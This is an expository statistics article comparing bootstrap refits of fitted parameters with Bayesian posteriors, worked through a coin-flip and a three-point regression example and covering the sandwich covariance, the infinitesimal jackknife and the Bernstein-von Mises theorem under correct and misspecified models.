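# Parameter distributions from resampled training data and their relation to the Bayesian posterior

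## Two distributions over the same parameters

The bootstrap is a statistical method for measuring how much an estimate would change if the data had come out differently. It builds new datasets by drawing at random from the original data, fits the same model to each one, and collects the fitted parameters into a distribution. Bayesian inference, which uses probability to express belief, also produces a distribution over parameter values, called the posterior. The two distributions are often similar and sometimes identical, but they start from different ideas of what is uncertain. Ten coin flips, seven of them heads, can illustrate both.

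### The model and its best fit

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for the data, with one member for each value of its parameters $\theta$. The coin model has a single parameter, the probability of heads, and takes the flips to be independent. A loss $l_i(\theta)$ measures how badly a parameter value fits data point $i$. The optimal parameters $\hat\theta$ are the values that make the total loss over all $n$ data points as small as possible:

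$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n l_i(\theta).$$

The choice of loss determines what the optimal parameters estimate. *Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) lists the usual cases: squared error leads to the mean, absolute error to the median, and the negative logarithm of a model's probability density to the distribution in the model closest to the true one, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

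That last loss comes from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model, as a function of $\theta$. A particular sequence of seven heads and three tails has probability $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, so the total loss is $-7\log\theta - 3\log(1-\theta)$. Its slope is zero where $7/\theta = 3/(1-\theta)$, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta = 0.7$, the share of heads.

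The estimate's target is $\theta_0$, the value that minimises the average loss over the true distribution of the data instead of over the $n$ observed points. For the coin, $\theta_0$ is the long-run share of heads. Such a target usually exists even when the model is wrong. Giordano and Broderick (2024), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, call a model misspecified when none of its parameter values gives the true distribution of a data point. A normal curve whose standard deviation is fixed at 1 is misspecified for measurements with a standard deviation of 2, but the target for its mean is still the true mean. The coin model cannot be misspecified for a single flip, because every possible distribution over heads and tails corresponds to some value of $\theta$. It can only be wrong about how flips relate to each other, for instance if each flip tends to repeat the one before.

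### Data that could have been otherwise

Suppose someone flips the same coin another ten times, then another ten, and so on, and computes the share of heads, $\hat\theta$, for each set. The distribution of $\hat\theta$ over such datasets is the sampling distribution, and its standard deviation is the standard error. The flips and any estimate computed from them are random, while the true value $\theta_0$ is fixed.

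With ten flips, $\hat\theta$ can take eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its sampling distribution has mean $\theta_0$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\theta_0(1-\theta_0)/10}$, which is 0.158 for a fair coin and 0.095 for a coin with $\theta_0 = 0.9$. Someone who has only the original ten flips cannot calculate this standard deviation, because it depends on $\theta_0$, the number they are trying to estimate.

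The statistician Bradley Efron proposed getting around this by using the sample in place of the unknown source. His procedure from *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979), applied to optimal parameters, is as follows.

1. Treat the $n$ observed data points as if they were the whole source, with probability $1/n$ on each.
2. Draw $n$ points from them at random, with replacement. Some points will turn up more than once and others not at all.
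3. Refit the model to the resampled dataset and record its optimal parameters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, always drawing from the original data, and collect the refits.

The collected refits approximate the bootstrap distribution. *The Bootstrap and Bagging*, part of the user's guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian models, gives an example with four data points. One resample might consist of points 2, 1, 1 and 3, so the refit counts point 1 twice and omits point 4.

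For the coin, each draw is heads with probability 0.7, so the share of heads in a resample has the same distribution as the share of heads in ten flips of a coin with $\theta = 0.7$. Efron's simplest illustration is this same two-outcome case. The standard deviation of the refits can be calculated without simulation, and is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/10} = 0.145$. About 27% of resamples contain seven heads again, and about 3% contain no tails.

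Most models have no such formula, so the refits have to be run. The guide to Stan suggests that around a hundred are enough for a rough standard error, but that the ends of an interval need many more. In its worked example, a straight line fitted to 50 points, six runs of 100 refits on the same data gave standard errors for the intercept ranging from 0.206 to 0.249. Extra refits reduce this variation but not the error from using the sample in place of the source, which the lecture notes in Carnegie Mellon's *Bootstrap* (2020) list separately. For example, if the coin is fair, a million resamples from seven heads and three tails will still behave like flips of a coin with $\theta = 0.7$.

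This also explains why the bootstrap distribution is centred on $\hat\theta = 0.7$, while the sampling distribution of estimates from fresh data is centred on $\theta_0$. The bootstrap uses how far the refits fall from $\hat\theta$ to estimate how far $\hat\theta$ tends to fall from $\theta_0$.

A confidence interval turns that scatter into a range. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, defined it as a pair of limits, computed from the data, that enclose the true value with a chosen probability, whatever that value is. The limits are random because the data are. Coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which the interval contains the true value, and a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Neyman stated explicitly that the probability applies to the procedure before the data arrive. Once a sample has produced limits of, say, 1 and 2, the true value either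 lies between them or does not, and his theory gives no further probability.

The simplest 95% bootstrap interval runs from the 2.5% point of the refits to the 97.5% point. For seven heads in ten flips, it runs from 0.4 to 1.0. On small samples, its coverage can be far below 95%. If a coin has $\theta_0 = 0.9$, ten flips all come up heads 35% of the time. Every resample is then all heads, every refit equals 1, and the interval is the single point 1, which excludes 0.9. The interval therefore covers the true value at most 65% of the time.

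### Data that stay as they are

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution over $\theta$ that expresses what somebody believes before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\theta)\, p(\text{data} \mid \theta).$$

The uniform prior has density 1 for all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so after seven heads and three tails the posterior is proportional to $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, with a rescaling constant of 1,320. This is the distribution Beta(8,4), a member of a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. The general rule, given in the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's teaching notes *Bayesian inference on proportions*, is that a Beta($a$,$b$) prior and $y$ successes in $n$ trials lead to a Beta($a+y$, $b+n-y$) posterior.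 The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). The posterior mean is $8/12 = 0.667$ and the standard deviation is 0.131. The density peaks at 0.7, the optimal parameter, because a uniform prior leaves the shape of the likelihood unchanged.

In this calculation the data stay fixed at seven heads in ten, and the distribution describes belief about $\theta$, even though the coin itself may have one definite probability of heads. Neyman's example of the thousandth decimal of π illustrates the disagreement. He did not know the digit, but he would not call it a random variable, because no experiment could make it come out differently. A Bayesian who has not looked it up can give each possible digit a probability of one tenth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) calls Neyman's kind of probability physical, meaning a frequency or tendency in the world, and the Bayesian's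 kind epistemic, meaning a degree of belief or support.

The posterior also depends on the prior. Someone with good reason to think the coin nearly fair might start from Beta(50,50). The same ten flips would then give a posterior of Beta(57,53), with mean 0.518 and standard deviation 0.047. Efron's procedure has no step for including prior knowledge, so its output would still be centred on 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.145.

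A range that holds 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. For Beta(8,4) the central one runs from 0.39 to 0.89, so $\theta$ lies in that range with probability 0.95, given the model and the prior. People very often make the mistake of reading confidence intervals the same way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found this misreading in every population researchers had examined, including people with long experience. The misreading is often harmless in practice. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, revisits the statistician Leonard Savage's argument that when an estimate has a normal sampling distribution with a known standard error, and the prior is almost flat around the estimate, the usual 95% confidence interval is also very nearly a 95% credible interval. Misreading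 the interval then amounts to assuming such a prior without saying so, which does harm when the assumption is a bad one, for example when there was good reason to expect a value close to zero.

### One coin, two answers

Here are the two distributions for seven heads in ten flips, with the uniform prior on the Bayesian side.

| | Bootstrap distribution | Posterior, Beta(8,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 | everything between 0 and 1 |
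| Mean | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Standard deviation | 0.145 | 0.131 |
| Central 95% | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.89 |
| Probability above one half | 0.850 | 0.887 |

The two results are close for only ten data points and such different procedures because their variance formulas are similar. The bootstrap variance is $\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n$, and the posterior variance is $m(1-m)/(n+3)$, where $m$ is the posterior mean. As the number of flips grows, $m$ approaches $\hat\theta$ and the extra 3 becomes negligible. With 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the standard deviations are 0.01449 for the bootstrap and 0.01448 for the posterior.

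The two figures in the last row of the table mean different things. The first, 0.850, is the share of refits above one half, which is how often ten flips would give a majority of heads if the coin's probability of heads were exactly 0.7. The second, 0.887, is the probability that this coin favours heads, for a person who started from the uniform prior and then saw these ten flips. Only the second is about the coin's own $\theta$. The two distributions can also look very different. After ten heads in ten flips, the bootstrap distribution has no spread, while the posterior is Beta(11,1), with mean 0.917 and standard deviation 0.077.

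### Reading refits as a posterior, and checking a posterior with refits

Treating the histogram of bootstrap refits as a posterior is appealing because refitting needs only an optimiser, which most models already have, whereas computing a posterior over many parameters can be much harder. Efron warned in 1979 that the bootstrap provides "approximate frequency statements, not approximate likelihood statements". Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, granted that the posterior reading was formally incorrect but argued that it "isn't so incorrect after all", because Efron's bootstrap approximates a genuine posterior under a very weak prior on the whole distribution of the data. Whether this justifies the reading depends on the model, the sample size and the resampling method (some versions give the data points random continuous weights instead of whole-number counts).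 Statisticians still dispute what the resulting distribution means.

The reverse task is to check a posterior by resampling the data. A posterior mean is computed from data, so it has a sampling distribution like any other estimate. Giordano and Broderick compare its variance under resampling with the posterior variance. The posterior variance describes uncertainty about the parameter, assuming the model is right. The variance under resampling measures how much the posterior mean would change with different but realistic data, whether or not the model is right.

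The coin passes this check. Under the uniform prior, the posterior mean after $k$ heads in ten is $(k+1)/12$. Its standard deviation across bootstrap datasets is 0.121, slightly less than the posterior standard deviation of 0.131. Posterior standard deviations did worse in the simulations in *poscosea* (2026), which presents a fast method for testing the sensitivity of Bayesian models. They were consistently smaller than the actual scatter of the posterior means across simulated datasets, and the 95% credible intervals covered the true value less than 95% of the time. An approximate bootstrap came much closer to the actual scatter.

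Checking a posterior is harder than checking a point estimate, because each resampled dataset requires computing a full posterior instead of running a single optimisation. The result is a collection of distributions, each with its own centre and spread.

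## How the best-fitting parameters move when the data are resampled

For models without an exact formula like the coin's, we can approximate the spread of the refits well from the original fit alone. To do this, we treat a resample as the original dataset with new weights on its points, and calculate how far the optimum moves when those weights change a little.

### Resampling as random weights

A resample made up of points 2, 1, 1 and 3 has the same total loss as the original four points with weights 2, 1, 1 and 0. Every refit therefore minimises a weighted loss,

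$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, l_i(\theta),$$

where $w_i$ counts how often point $i$ appears in the resample. Setting every weight to 1 gives back the original $\hat\theta$. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, use the same notation for cross-validation, which tests a model on points withheld from the fit and so gives those points a weight of zero.

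Efron's bootstrap makes $n$ equally likely draws from the data, so the weights follow a multinomial distribution. Each weight has mean 1 and variance $1 - 1/n$, and any two have covariance $-1/n$ because a draw that lands on one point cannot land on another. This dependence is slight in a large dataset, and Obuchi and Kabashima (2018), in *Semi-Analytic Resampling in Lasso*, ignore it and treat the weights as independent Poisson counts. Either way, about 37% of the weights in a typical resample are zero.

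### The shift in the optimum

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $l_i$ at $\hat\theta$, which lists its slopes, one for each parameter. A point with a nonzero gradient would fit better if the parameters moved. At the optimum the gradients add up to zero, so no small move lowers the total loss. New weights upset this balance, and the optimum moves to wherever the weighted gradients cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \nabla l_i(\hat\theta(w)) = 0.$$

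For a small move, each gradient changes by roughly $h_i$ times the move, where $h_i$ is the Hessian of $l_i$ at $\hat\theta$, the matrix of its second derivatives. To first order, then,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i g_i + \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i h_i\Big)\big(\hat\theta(w) - \hat\theta\big) \approx 0.$$

One more simplification avoids recomputing the curvature for every resample. The weights average 1, so in a large dataset $\sum w_i h_i$ is close to the unweighted sum $nH$, where $H$ is the average Hessian. Substituting $nH$ and solving gives

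$$\hat\theta(w) - \hat\theta \approx -H^{-1}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i g_i.$$

Since the unweighted gradients sum to zero, writing $w_i - 1$ in place of $w_i$ changes nothing. The shift is therefore a sum over data points, in which point $i$ contributes $w_i - 1$ times

$$I_i = \frac{d\hat\theta(w)}{dw_i}\Big|_{w=1} = -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_i.$$

This is the influence of point $i$ on the optimal parameters, the rate at which they change as the point's weight changes. Papers on deleting data often reverse the sign. Data points also influence posterior averages, and Giordano and Broderick estimate these influences from posterior draws.

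### The sandwich covariance

In the shift formula only the weights are random, so their covariance determines the covariance of the refits. With the multinomial variances and covariances above,

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_i w_i g_i\Big) = \sum_i g_i g_i^\top - \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^\top = nS.$$

The second term vanishes because the gradients sum to zero. What remains is $n$ times $S$, the average of the outer products $g_i g_i^\top$, each of which is a table of all the pairwise products of one point's slopes. Multiplying by $H^{-1}/n$ on both sides gives the sandwich covariance:

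$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat\theta(w)\big) \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} S H^{-1}.$$

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls the outer matrix the bread and the middle one the meat.

$S$ measures how much the gradients of individual data points vary at $\hat\theta$. If these gradients are all near zero, no reweighting can move the optimum far, but if they are large and cancel only in total, a few extra copies of one point can move it a long way. $H$ measures the curvature of the loss at the optimum, which limits this movement. For a single parameter and fixed $S$, doubling the curvature halves the standard deviation of the refits. With several parameters, the refits vary most in directions where the loss is flat relative to the variation in the gradients. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies $H$ by 10 and $S$ by 100, which leaves the sandwich unchanged because rescaling the loss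 does not move the optimum.

The same expansion explains why the bootstrap estimates the sampling distribution. For fresh data, the expansion is around the target $\theta_0$ instead of $\hat\theta$. The gradient at $\theta_0$ is then an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly normal in large samples, with a covariance proportional to $1/n$. The estimate $\hat\theta$ therefore has a sandwich covariance, with $H$ and $S$ averaged over the true data distribution. The bootstrap replaces those averages with averages over the sample. Neither argument assumes that the model is correct, so the formula also holds for misspecified models.

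For the coin, $H$ and $S$ both equal $1/(0.7 \times 0.3) = 4.76$, and the formula gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/10} = 0.145$, which matches the bootstrap value. The match is exact because the share of heads is a linear function of the weights.

The infinitesimal jackknife, a much older method, gives the same matrix. The ordinary jackknife estimates variance by deleting one data point at a time and refitting. The infinitesimal version instead changes each weight by a vanishingly small amount, which requires only the influences, and estimates the covariance as $\sum_i I_i I_i^\top$. Substituting the formula for $I_i$ turns this sum into $H^{-1}SH^{-1}/n$, so for optimal parameters the infinitesimal jackknife and the sandwich covariance are the same calculation and require no refitting.

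Existing refits can also provide estimates of each data point's influence. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) describes a version of the infinitesimal jackknife that regresses the bootstrap estimates on the data weights and takes the variance of the fitted linear part. This helps when derivatives are unavailable, but it requires the refitting that derivatives avoid.

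### Three points by hand

Take the model $y = \theta x$ and fit it by least squares to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6). With the loss $l_i = \tfrac12(y_i - \theta x_i)^2$, the optimum is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} = 1.643.$$

The gradients $-x_i(y_i - \hat\theta x_i)$ are 0.643, 2.571 and −3.214, which sum to zero. The first two points would fit better with a smaller slope and the third with a larger one. The second derivatives $x_i^2$ average to $H = 14/3 = 4.667$, and the squared gradients average to $S = 5.786$. The sandwich variance is $5.786/(3 \times 4.667^2) = 0.0886$, so the standard deviation is 0.298.

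Drawing three times with replacement from three points gives 27 equally likely resamples, few enough to refit the model to each one. The table groups the resamples by how many copies of each point they contain.

| Copies of points 1, 2, 3 | Ways out of 27 | Refit | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1.643 | 1.643 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.367 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.230 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 1.818 | 1.781 |
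| 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 1.947 | 2.056 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.529 | 1.505 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.818 | 1.918 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.505 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.092 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 2.000 | 2.332 |

The refits have a standard deviation of 0.363, against 0.298 from the formula. They differ because the linear formula uses the curvature of the original data, while each refit uses the curvature of its own resample. For example, in the resample that drops the second point and includes the third twice, the weighted gradients sum to $0.643 - 2 \times 3.214 = -5.786$. The formula divides this imbalance by the original total curvature of 14, which raises the slope by 0.413 to 2.056. The resample's own curvature is $1 + 2 \times 9 = 19$, and dividing by 19 instead raises the slope by 0.305 to 1.947, which matches the refit exactly.

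That corrected calculation is one step of Newton's method, a standard optimisation procedure, starting from the old optimum:

$$\hat\theta(w) \approx \hat\theta - \Big(\sum_i w_i h_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i w_i g_i.$$

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compare the Newton step with the linear formula and point out that the Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss. The gradient of a quadratic loss changes in proportion to the change in the parameters, so the linear formula's only error comes from using the curvature of the loss on the original data. For other losses, the Newton step also has an error, because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

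The linear formula uses the curvature of the original data, which distorts the two sides of the distribution differently. Eight of the 27 resamples omit the third point, which supplies nine fourteenths of that curvature. With so little curvature left, the refit falls to 1, while the formula gives values between 1.09 and 1.51. In resamples with extra copies of the third point, the formula's values are too high. The refits therefore average 1.526, while the linear predictions average exactly the original optimum, 1.643, because every weight has mean 1.

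Further terms of the Taylor series recover some of this asymmetry. A second-order formula predicts 1.909 for the resample above, which reduces the error from 0.109 to 0.039. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) develops such expansions and shows that the first-order version with bootstrap weights is equivalent to the usual large-sample normal approximation. In the large-sample limit, drawing thousands of random weights and applying the linear formula to them therefore gives no information beyond the sandwich covariance. In smaller samples those draws can still be skewed, as the coin's refits are, but they miss any skewness that comes from the terms the formula drops.

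A dataset of three points, one of them dominant, is a hard test of the linear formula. Giordano and colleagues prove that the formula's error is at most a constant times $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ bounds how much the reweighting changes the average gradient and the average Hessian. For bootstrap weights on $n$ data points, both $\delta$ and the shift in the parameters typically shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The error then shrinks like $1/n$, so a hundred times as much data makes the error relative to the shift about ten times smaller.

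### Conditions on the model and the data

The derivation assumes that the gradients sum to zero at a single best point, but some resamples have no such point. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, a resample may contain only points that some boundary separates perfectly into yes and no. The coefficients can then grow without limit while the loss keeps falling. The simulations in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) count a refit as failed if, for example, it has not converged within 50 Newton steps, and average over the successful ones. Excluding failed refits is harmless when they are rare, but when they are common it removes the most extreme resamples and makes the spread look too small. The linear formula also hides the problem because it gives a finite number even when no best-fitting parameters exist.

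The argument also fails when the optimum is at the edge of the allowed range, because the gradients there need not sum to zero. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with Random Effects* (2026), which deals with coefficients that cannot be negative, warns that estimates at or near zero can have truncated, non-normal distributions. It recommends one-sided tests or percentiles of the bootstrap draws instead of a symmetric normal interval.

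The loss has to be smooth enough for a second derivative to describe it. Absolute error fails this condition because its second derivative is zero everywhere except at a kink. The lasso also fails it. This form of regression adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many of them to exactly zero. Resampling can change a coefficient from zero to nonzero or back, and a straight-line approximation from the original fit misses that change. For the lasso, Obuchi and Kabashima use an approximation from statistical physics that computes averages over all resamples directly.

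$H$ must also be invertible, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. If two inputs in a regression are identical, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, so the loss is flat in one direction and $H$ has no inverse. Neural networks routinely have such flat directions. Resampling can create more of them, because a typical resample contains only about 63% of the original points. Ordinary least squares with 700 parameters and 1,000 data points usually has a unique optimum, but its bootstrap refits do not.

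Finally, the multinomial weights assume that the data points are independent. Copying every row of a dataset ten times leaves $H$ and $S$ unchanged but makes $n$ ten times larger, so the formula gives a standard error smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, even though the copies add no information. Repeated measurements of the same person cause a milder form of this error. Resampling whole people corrects it, as does the equivalent method of summing each person's gradients before forming the outer products. *Fast Penalized Generalized Estimating Equations for Large Longitudinal Functional Datasets* (2025) resamples whole groups in this way, taking one step per resample with $H$ held fixed. In preliminary simulations, its intervals had coverage comparable to that of sandwich intervals, as expected, since both calculations share the same first-order formula.

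### The linear formula against full refitting

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) tests the formula on a neural network. To build prediction intervals, Gibson draws continuous random weights, uses the linear formula to compute the shift in the network's parameters, and carries that shift through to the predictions. Gibson also retrained the network for each resample on one regression problem. The mean predictions and 90% intervals from the two methods are nearly the same in the plot.

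This evidence is encouraging but thin. The paper gives no error figures for the comparison, and both sets of intervals include observation noise, the scatter of individual measurements around the curve, which widens them equally and can hide a difference in how far the parameters moved. On a second problem, predicting California house prices, 95% intervals from the linear formula covered only 89.1% of the true values. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at prediction time, reached 94.7%. Gibson did not report full retraining for the house prices, so the shortfall could come from the linear formula, from the simplified versions of $H$ that large networks require, or from the bootstrap itself. The paper's figures also need some caution because they are inconsistent: the coverage of a rival Bayesian network is around 55% in the text but averages 86% in the table.

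Narahara, Kawashima and Kanamori (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Bootstrap Error Estimation and Sketch-Size Selection for Sketched Ridge Regression*. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and sketching compresses a dataset into a smaller number of random combinations of its rows. They resampled the compressed rows and estimated a 95% bound on the error in the coefficients, once by refitting and once with the linear formula, with the same weights for both. The two bounds differed by a median of 1.45%, and by less than 4.01% in nine cases out of ten. The median difference fell from 2.08% with five rows per coefficient to 1.05% with twenty, as the theory predicts.

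The linear formula is less accurate when there are many parameters relative to the number of data points. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) fitted logistic regressions to image, text and audio data, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points, and compared the predicted effect with the actual effect of refitting. The formula typically underestimated the effect. In one experiment, the error grew as the number of points fell towards the number of parameters. On a dataset with 2,048 features and 1,800 points, the formula became accurate only under a strong penalty on the coefficients.

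The cause is again the outdated curvature. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that, for a single deleted point, the linear formula and the Newton step differ only in whether the Hessian still includes that point's contribution. In regression models, the correction is to divide the point's influence by $1 - q_i$, where $q_i$ is its leverage, roughly its share of the total curvature. The third point in the hand-worked example has a leverage of 9/14. Without the correction, the formula predicts that deleting this point lowers the slope by 0.230, to 1.413. Dividing the drop by 5/14 increases it to 0.643, which gives the correct refitted slope of 1. Rubinstein and Hopkins add up these rescaled influences over all the deleted points, and their predictions were close to the actual refits on essentially every dataset.

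The results of deletion tests apply only partly to the bootstrap. Deleting points reduces the total weight and therefore the curvature, which explains some of the underestimation, but a bootstrap resample keeps the total weight at $n$. A resample also omits more than a third of the points, far more than the 5% in these experiments. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove error rates for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. When $k$ points chosen at random are missing from $n$ and the model has $d$ parameters, the typical error of the Newton step is proportional to $kd/n^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The linear formula is clearly worse when $d$ is much larger than $k$. Their proof also assumes few deletions, since it requires both $k$ and $d$ to be far below $\sqrt n$.

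### Choosing between refits and the formula

The sandwich covariance is usually enough for a standard error when the dataset is large relative to the number of parameters, and it needs no resampling. *Delicatessen* (2022), a Python package, computes the derivatives in the bread numerically or by automatic differentiation. Refitting is worth the extra computation for small samples, for skewed distributions, and for the ends of intervals, which depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its spread.

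How much time the linear formula saves depends on how long a refit takes. Narahara and colleagues generated replicates only about 2.1 times faster with it, because a ridge regression is already quick to solve. Giordano and colleagues applied it to cross-validation of a gene-expression model with about 39,000 parameters. The original fit took 42 seconds and the Hessian around 360, after which each new set of weights took almost no time. Refitting took about as long as computing the Hessian in the smallest cases and up to ten times longer in the largest. The Hessian was practical to use only because most of its entries were zero, since inverting a full matrix of that size would have taken too much computation.

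If the refits are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from $B$ of them has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2B}$, which is 7% for 100 refits and 2% for 1,000. To measure the error at the end of an interval, Narahara and colleagues used 50,000 refits to locate the 95% point of a bootstrap distribution, then repeatedly estimated it from far fewer. The estimate was too low 73% of the time with 20 refits and 55% of the time with 49. With 99, 199 or 499 refits, it was too low in 44% to 47% of runs, so the estimates were no longer biased low, though an individual run could still miss in either direction. Using a somewhat higher-ranked refit as the 95% point cut the rate of underestimates to between 2.5% and 4.2%. This adjustment needs at least 59 refits, because with fewer, even the largest falls below the true 95% point more than 5% of the time.

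Starting each refit from the old optimum saves time, because the new optimum is usually nearby. One Newton step may be enough, and for convex losses, which have no separate local minima, further steps normally converge to the exact refit. In the non-negative factorisation study, a single step per resample avoids repeating a slow constrained optimisation. However, if the optimiser halts as soon as the loss stops improving noticeably, it may barely leave its starting point, and the refits will look less scattered than they should. When the loss has several minima, refits that start from the old optimum also tend to stay near it and miss the variation that new random starts would reveal. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that retraining a neural network generally gives a different model even on identical data.

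The original fit needs the same care, because the linear formula assumes that its gradients sum to zero. In the gene-expression study, Giordano and colleagues found that several common optimisers stopped at points where the gradient was still fairly large and the approximation worked poorly. Switching to a high-quality second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope, brought the predictions considerably closer to the refits.

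## When the bootstrap distribution matches the posterior and when it does not

For 700 heads in 1,000 coin flips, the bootstrap distribution and the posterior had the same standard deviation to four decimal places. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem explains this agreement. In most cases where the two distributions differ, one of the theorem's conditions fails.

### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem

With enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the optimal parameters, and its spread depends only on the amount of data and the curvature of the loss. In symbols, as $n$ grows,

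$$\sup_B \Big|\, P(\theta \in B \mid \text{data}) - N\big(\hat\theta,\, H^{-1}/n\big)(B) \,\Big| \to 0.$$

The left side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and the normal distribution assign to any set $B$ of parameter values. The loss is the negative log-likelihood. The theorem requires independent data from a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, a unique target $\theta_0$ inside the allowed range, and a prior whose density is continuous and positive around $\theta_0$. Laplace proved an early version in 1820, and the theorem is named for later work by Bernstein (1917) and von Mises (1931).

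In outline, the proof starts with the posterior, which is proportional to the prior times $\exp(-\sum l_i(\theta))$. The gradients sum to zero at the optimum $\hat\theta$, so nearby the total loss is roughly its minimum plus $\tfrac{n}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)$. The exponential is therefore approximately a normal curve with covariance $H^{-1}/n$. Its width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the prior is almost constant across it and cancels when the posterior is normalized.

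*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) relaxes the conditions further by replacing the usual smoothness assumptions with convexity of the loss. The individual losses can then have kinks, as absolute error does, as long as their average over the true distribution is smooth near its minimum.

### Why a correct model makes the two covariances equal

The refits have the sandwich covariance $H^{-1}SH^{-1}/n$, which equals the posterior's $H^{-1}/n$ when $S = H$. A correct model guarantees this equality in large samples. Write the loss as $-\log p_\theta(x)$. Its second derivative is

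$$-\nabla^2 \log p_\theta = (\nabla \log p_\theta)(\nabla \log p_\theta)^\top - \frac{\nabla^2 p_\theta}{p_\theta}.$$

Averaging both sides over data drawn from $p_\theta$ turns the last term into $\int \nabla^2 p_\theta(x)\,dx$, the second derivative of the total probability. This is zero because the total probability is 1 for every $\theta$, so the average Hessian equals the average outer product of the gradients. If the model is correct, the data come from $p_{\theta_0}$, so $H$ and $S$ approach the same matrix as $n$ grows.

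The equality depends on the loss being a true negative log-likelihood. Multiplying the loss by 10 doesn't change the parameters found by each refit, but it divides the variance of a posterior built from that loss by 10.

Even when the centre and spread agree, the shapes can differ slightly. Hjort compared resampling with an exact posterior under a flexible prior on the whole data distribution, and found that the posterior was about twice as skewed. In the coin example, with 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the skewness is −0.028 for the bootstrap and −0.055 for the posterior. Both values approach zero as the sample grows, so the difference matters mainly for the ends of intervals in small samples.

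### A misspecified model

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends the theorem to misspecified models. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$ with covariance $H^{-1}/n$ and narrows onto the best-fitting value $\theta_0$. But $S$ need not equal $H$, so the posterior's width can be wrong, and more data does not correct it.

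Suppose the measurements have a true variance of 4, and the model treats them as normal with an unknown mean $\theta$ and a variance of 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$ plus a constant, so $H = 1$, and the gradients $\theta - x$ have variance $S = 4$. With 100 measurements and a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. The optimal parameter is the sample mean $\bar x$, which has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ across fresh datasets. The 95% credible interval is $\bar x \pm 0.196$. Since 0.196 is only 0.98 standard deviations of $\bar x$, the interval covers the true mean 67% of the time.

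With 10,000 measurements, both standard deviations are ten times smaller and the coverage is still 67%. If the true variance were 0.25, the interval would instead cover the true mean too often, 99.99% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart use this model to show that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

The bootstrap gives the correct standard error of 0.2 here, while the posterior understates how far the estimate may be from the true mean. The posterior is still correct for somebody who is certain that the variance is 1, but a sample variance near 4 in 100 measurements is strong evidence against that assumption. The simplest fix is to let the model estimate the variance. A more general fix is to bag the posterior, which means averaging it over bootstrap datasets.

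Both distributions give poor prediction intervals for the next measurement. A 95% interval that combines the posterior with the model's noise covers the next value 67% of the time, and replacing the posterior with the bootstrap refits raises this only to 68%. Nearly all the prediction error comes from the noise, and both calculations use the model's incorrect noise variance.

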